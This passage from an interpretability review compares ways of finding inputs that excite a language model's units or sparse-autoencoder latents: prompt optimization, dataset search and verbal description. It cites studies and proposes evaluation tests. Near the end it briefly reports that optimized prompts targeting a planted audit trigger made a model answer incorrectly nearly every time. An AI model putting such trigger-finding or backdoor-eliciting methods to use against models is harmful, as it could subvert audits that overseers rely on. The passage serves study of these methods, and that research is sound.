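Duan and colleagues conclude that models pick out the keywords, ignore the noise and infer the right order. In one model they tested, removing a word from the original passage usually changed the final hidden vector more than removing an added token. But the shuffled text also contains all the keywords, and models did much worse on it, so either the added tokens carry some information or the search put the words in a more helpful order. When they banned the original words from the search, the results were much poorer, so the method depends heavily on those words.

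All three experiments matched a model's output. A prompt that excites a single unit has far less to match, so it could contain more tokens that are there by chance. Still, an unreadable prompt may consist of a few meaningful tokens among fillers. A researcher who discards it could lose real evidence, but reading meaning into every token would be just as wrong. Researchers can check which tokens matter by deleting each one in turn, which takes only 12 runs of the model for a 12-token prompt.

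### Different routes to the same result

Even a prompt with the right keywords might excite a unit through a path that ordinary text doesn't use. Images optimized for a class took a different path from photographs through much of GoogLeNet, and a fooling circuit exploits such a difference. Two groups have made similar comparisons for text, but their prompts were optimized for the model's output rather than to excite a unit.

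In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) asked two small OPT models for facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. They compared prompts written by people with five-token prompts from AutoPrompt and with sequences of five free vectors. On the larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the human-written prompts gave correct answers 29% of the time, the AutoPrompt prompts 46% and the vector sequences 58%.

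The researchers recorded which neurons each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. Among prompts of the same kind, those that activated more of the same neurons also produced the same answer more often. This relationship nearly disappeared between human and AutoPrompt prompts, where the correlation on the larger model was 0.13, compared with 0.60 among human prompts.

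Kervadec and colleagues suggest that only natural prompts use a truly linguistic circuit. Part of their evidence is that the neurons typical of human prompts respond mainly to ordinary words, while those typical of the other prompts often respond to code or symbols. But only four neurons in each model met their criteria for being typical of AutoPrompt's prompts. The overlap between kinds of prompt also tended to be higher in the larger model, so the difference may shrink as models grow.

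*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) compared ordinary prompts with their optimized counterparts on 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters. At each layer, a linear classifier distinguished the two with high accuracy from a few entries of the last token's vector. Such classifiers did little better than chance at separating ordinary prompts from randomly generated ones, which one would expect to be easy.

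The researchers then set the most distinctive entries to zero and checked how the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. In most layers, this changed the predictions for ordinary prompts about as much as for optimized ones. George Washington University's *Intriguing properties of language models* concludes that the evidence does not support a dedicated subspace that alone explains why optimized prompts work.

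They also applied the model's final readout to every layer to get the next-token prediction at each stage. In instruction-tuned models, the predictions for the two prompts were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged again in the last few. The final convergence is expected because the search selected prompts for matching outputs. The gap in the middle layers is more relevant because many of the latents that researchers study are there, but its size is hard to interpret because training fits the readout only to the last layer.

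If a prompt excites a unit through an unusual mechanism, it is still an example of an input sufficient to excite the unit, but it is poor evidence of how ordinary text does so.

### Optimization, dataset search and verbal description

A third way to interpret a direction is to prompt a language model to explain it. In one version, the researcher asks the model what a placeholder word means and inserts the direction into the model's residual stream at that word's position. The model then generates an answer in ordinary language, and the researcher needs no corpus or search.

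| Method | Cost | What it can find | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset search | One pass over a corpus for all units | Anything in the corpus | Mistaking an accident of the corpus for the unit's meaning |
| Optimization | About 80 to 200 seconds per search, with several searches per unit | Any sequence of tokens, if the search reaches it | Stopping at a low peak or returning a freak input |
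| Verbal description | Under a minute per direction | Anything the model can put into words | A fluent description of something that does not excite the unit |

The best choice depends on the number of units. In the ADAPT benchmark, each optimization run took about 80 seconds on one GPU. At that speed, one run for each of the 16,000 latents in one layer's sparse autoencoder would take 15 days. But if a researcher has just derived a direction, or wants to study a combination of latents, the whole corpus may have to go through the model again. Cardoso and colleagues think this takes too much compute for many such targets, and optimization then takes less.

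Verbal description is faster than either but less reliable. It works much worse on small models, which are less able to describe their own activations, and the examples it produces may not activate the latent at all, according to 2024 work that applied EPO to Gemma.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* trained a model to write texts that activate a given latent, but even this model failed on 11% of latents. These failures are easy to detect because a researcher can measure the activation of each text. A written description of what a latent responds to is harder to check because someone first has to write texts that fit it.

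A verbal description may also reflect what a latent does to the model's output rather than what activates the latent. When a researcher inserts a direction into the residual stream and asks the model to describe it, the answer depends on what later layers do with the direction, whereas the latent's activation depends on earlier layers and the sparse autoencoder's encoder. For example, a latent might respond to the word "not" and make the model predict an apology. The model could then describe the direction as "apologies".

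Labels written from a latent's top dataset examples, like those on Neuronpedia, are a different kind of verbal description and inherit the errors of dataset search.

The three methods make different mistakes, so agreement between them is better evidence than a strong result from one. But none of them replaces a random sample of active passages for showing what usually excites a unit. Dataset search can supply this sample with little extra work if it keeps examples from the whole range of activations, not only the top.

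### Tests suited to text

The most direct test is to have people or language models predict a unit's activation on new passages from several corpora. One group would first see the unit's optimized prompts, another its top dataset examples, a third a random sample of passages that activate it, and a fourth a verbal description.

A label's score depends on which passages are used to test it. For the invented unit, the label "cancelled flights" would fit all ten of the strongest passages but only 45 of 1,000 typical active ones, while "travel disruption" would fit all ten and 985 of the 1,000. The two labels would therefore score the same on a test that used only the strongest passages. The test also needs many inactive passages, because without them a label such as "any text" would get a perfect score.

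Researchers score explanations of latents in this way, but those explanations usually come from dataset examples. Nobody appears to have published such a test for optimized prompts. The ADAPT study came closest, but its raters already knew what each latent was supposed to detect. The 2026 agent system also predicts activations, but on texts it writes itself.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of internal paths for prompts that maximize a unit, either. Such a study could follow the GoogLeNet experiment. For the "example" neuron in layer 10, it would compare activity in layers 1 to 9 on optimized prompts with activity on real passages that excite the neuron equally. The real passages should include lists, search queries and badly spelled messages, because they are unusual too. If optimized prompts differed from typical passages no more than these unusual ones do, the objection about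 routes would be much weaker.

Researchers have run only one of the three tests, planted answers, on token searches for text. EPO mostly failed to find the passwords in *ContextBench*. It did much better when it targeted the probe for the planted audit trigger, and the resulting prompts made the model answer incorrectly nearly 100% of the time.

Researchers would learn more from a planted unit than from a planted password. They could train a unit to respond weakly to late trains, strongly to cancelled flights and occasionally to chess, with known frequencies. They could then score each method separately on whether it finds any input that activates the unit, the input that activates it most strongly, the kind that usually activates it, and every kind it responds to. Success would not guarantee that a method works on real units, because a planted unit might be simpler than those that ordinary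 training produces. Failure would be more informative, because researchers would know exactly what the method had missed.
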